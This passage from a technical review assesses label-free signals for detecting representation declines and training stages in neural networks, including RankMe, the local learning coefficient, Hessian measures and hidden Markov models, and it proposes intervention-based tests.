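| DSE and Self-Cluster | How the images' features relate to each other | 2 each |

NE-Sum, the stable rank of the centred activations, did no better than the training loss. RankMe detected only two more declines than the loss did.

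The best signals also raised false alarms in the 13 runs without a decline: TwoNN in six or seven, $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$ in five and SIGReg in two. If declines were as rare as one run in ten, even SIGReg's rates would imply about four false alarms for every timely one.

These scores are also inflated, because Kakati picked the best of well over a hundred combinations after seeing the results. Chance accounts for some of the hits. Checkpoints came every ten epochs, so the window covered three of them. Kakati scored runs from epoch 30 to epoch 300, or to epoch 150 for encoders with a wider output network. One randomly placed alarm per run would fall in the window 11 per cent of the time in the longer runs and 23 per cent in the shorter ones. That would give between three and six hits in 26, compared with RankMe's best score of six.

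The narrow window may also hide late detections, since an alarm counted only if it came within one checkpoint of the onset. A slow method such as CUSUM needs a strong signal to react that quickly. However, CUSUM and EWMA both did so in an accidental experiment, when Kakati first computed LiDAR on groups of images that had the same energy but newly drawn shapes. With thresholds set by comparison with the control runs, they caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm.

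The spectrum worked in that case because the grouping tied its largest direction to energy, one of the factors that became harder to read. Building such groups requires knowing the factors in advance and being able to vary one while holding another fixed, which is impossible in ordinary training. Even with such groups, LiDAR rose during the decline, which users would normally interpret as an improvement.

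Label-free signals were also no use for the simpler task of choosing which checkpoint to keep. In all 28 declining runs, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe and the one with the lowest loss both came at or after the onset. Readability at either checkpoint was a median of 0.21 lower than at the best checkpoint, the same shortfall as at the last checkpoint.

This is strong evidence that rising effective rank does not mean that an encoder keeps what it has learned. It is weaker evidence about the formation of new structure, which might change the spectrum more clearly. Kakati used one image generator and small networks, and finalized the definition of onset after inspecting most of the runs. The readouts show that the factors became harder to extract, but not that the encoder had erased them.

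### Dividing training into stages with the LLC

Hoogland and colleagues took a different approach. They divided training into stages with the local learning coefficient (LLC) and then looked for changes inside the network that matched. The LLC depends on how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss. Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

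$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a second geometric quantity, often equal to 1.

If the loss rises like $w^2$ in one weight, the low-loss region has a width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, and that weight adds ½ to the LLC. If the loss rises like $w^4$, the region is wider, proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, and the weight adds ¼. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing. A higher LLC therefore means a more complex solution, roughly one in which more weights have to be set precisely.

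To estimate it, Hoogland and colleagues start a random walk at the current weights. The walk favours low loss, and a penalty keeps it close to the start. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right),$$

the average rise in the loss $\ell_n$ along the walk, multiplied by the number of examples $n$ and a setting $\beta$ that controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. The theory requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum, which a network in the middle of training usually has not reached. The estimates were stable in practice, but nobody has fully explained why.

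They placed stage boundaries at plateaus, where the smoothed LLC curve was momentarily flat. Their language model had five stages.

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow each token |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and starts to use word positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
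| After 17,000 | No major change found |

The stages cover the whole run, so every structure has to form during one of them, which makes the boundaries between stages better evidence. Hoogland and colleagues found, without using the LLC, that the model's predictions were closest to simple two-token statistics around step 900, and that removing its information about word positions made no difference until about the same step.

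The same boundaries between the first four stages appeared in all five seeds. In three seeds the final stage split into further stages, and no known structure accounts for them. The number and position of boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether the time axis is logarithmic, and how flat the curve has to be. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgement, so it is suitable for a test on new runs.

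Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective and say that nobody has yet demonstrated a prediction made before a transition. One obstacle is that Hoogland and colleagues fitted the smoothing to the whole curve, including later checkpoints. Another is the amount of computation needed to estimate the LLC, which took about 200 hours on a graphics processor for every checkpoint of this small model combined, while stable rank takes very little. Later runs with fewer random walks took about two hours each on Google's specialised chips.

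The direction in which the LLC moves is also an unreliable sign of new structure, because the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500 while previous-token heads were developing. Someone looking only for peaks would have interpreted that stage as a decline in complexity.

A whole-model LLC combines the effects of every component. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the LLC of one attention head at a time by letting the random walk change only that head's weights. When they grouped the heads by the shapes of their LLC curves, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had identified separately. For example, induction heads and heads that memorised common word sequences fell into different groups.

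This supports computing spectral indicators on single heads too. But the groups reflect the height and overall shape of each curve, so the match does not show that any particular turn in a curve happened when a head acquired its function. Wang and colleagues are also more confident in the order of their estimates than in the values themselves.

### Do Hessian measures find the same stages?

The Hessian describes how the loss changes around the current weights, and it takes less compute to estimate than the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues compared the two in a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. They tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. These measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, for instance, they fell while the LLC was still rising.

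The comparison favours the LLC because the LLC defined the four boundaries, so it finds them all by construction and no other measure can do better. The ordinary loss curve clearly showed two of the four, so it did better than the Hessian measures, and it takes almost no extra computation. A fairer test would date the changes independently, for example by the steep improvement in in-context learning between steps 1,000 and 40,000, and score both the LLC and the Hessian measures against those dates.

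The largest Hessian eigenvalues and the LLC can be expected to differ, because the eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves, which does not affect the LLC. For example, replacing a loss of $w^2$ with $100w^2$ multiplies the Hessian's eigenvalue by 100 but leaves the LLC at ½.

The Hessian's rank counts the directions in which the loss has nonzero second-order curvature, so it seems closer to the LLC, but it doesn't distinguish a direction with quartic growth from one with no effect. The losses $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$ have LLCs of ½ and ¼ at the origin, but both have a zero Hessian there, and so a rank of 0. In a real network, most eigenvalues are small instead of exactly zero, so the rank also depends on a cutoff.

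At about step 40,000 in the same model, the LLC stopped rising and started falling. Around that time, the matrices that represent tokens and positions began losing singular values. A rank measure on those matrices might have detected the boundary too, but Hoogland and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

### Phases from several measurements at once

A hidden Markov model can combine several indicators. It assumes that training passes through a small number of unobserved states, each with its own typical indicator values and probabilities of moving to the other states. Fitting the model assigns each checkpoint to a state, and a change of state marks a possible transition. According to Barez and colleagues, Hu and colleagues introduced this use of the model in 2023, with metrics recorded during training.

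The method makes it harder to pick a convenient peak by eye. But any of the input measurements may produce the boundary between two states. If the weight norm is one of them and changes quickly as weight decay takes effect, it may determine the boundary without any contribution from the rank measures.

To test what a rank measure adds, one would fit the model twice, once to the loss and weight norm alone and once with the rank measure included, and compare how close each fit's state boundaries fall to the known transition time on held-out runs. The usual method of assigning states uses the whole run, including later checkpoints, so a claim of early warning would need the version that uses only the checkpoints available at each point.

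### Moving or blocking the transition

Repeated runs can show that an indicator usually peaks near a transition, but a third event may cause both. Changing when the transition happens tests the link more directly. If a change to the setup delays the transition by 5,000 steps, a peak that marks the transition should also come about 5,000 steps later, while a peak caused by the learning-rate schedule should not move. Plotting peak time against transition time over many such runs would give a line with a slope near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second.

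A change used to delay or prevent the transition should have as little direct effect on the indicator as possible. Switching off weight decay can prevent grokking, but it also directly alters the singular values, so if a fall in rank disappears along with grokking, that is only weak evidence that the two are linked. Mixing activations, which Truong and colleagues used to delay grokking, also directly disturbs the activation spectrum.

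Kakati's experiments include a cleaner example. Nine of ten default runs showed the decline, but none did when the shape factors differed slightly between the two versions of each image and the test images, network and optimizer stayed the same. The alarm test did not include the runs with this change. If RankMe rose just as much in them, its rise would have nothing to do with the decline.

Researchers have already changed when induction heads form during training. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token head's function into the attention calculation, so that the circuit needed only one layer. One-layer models then acquired an in-context ability that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. The deeper models would show whether an indicator's peak moves with the transition, and ordinary one-layer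 models would serve as a control in which the transition doesn't occur.

That modification changes how attention works, which could itself affect the spectra of the query and key matrices. Changing the training text would interfere less. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the abrupt emergence of focused attention depends on repetition in the training data, so training on text with more or less repetition might shift the transition without changing the architecture or the optimizer. A rank measure on the relevant heads would then have to change direction earlier in some runs and later in others, at times the researchers had fixed before computing it.
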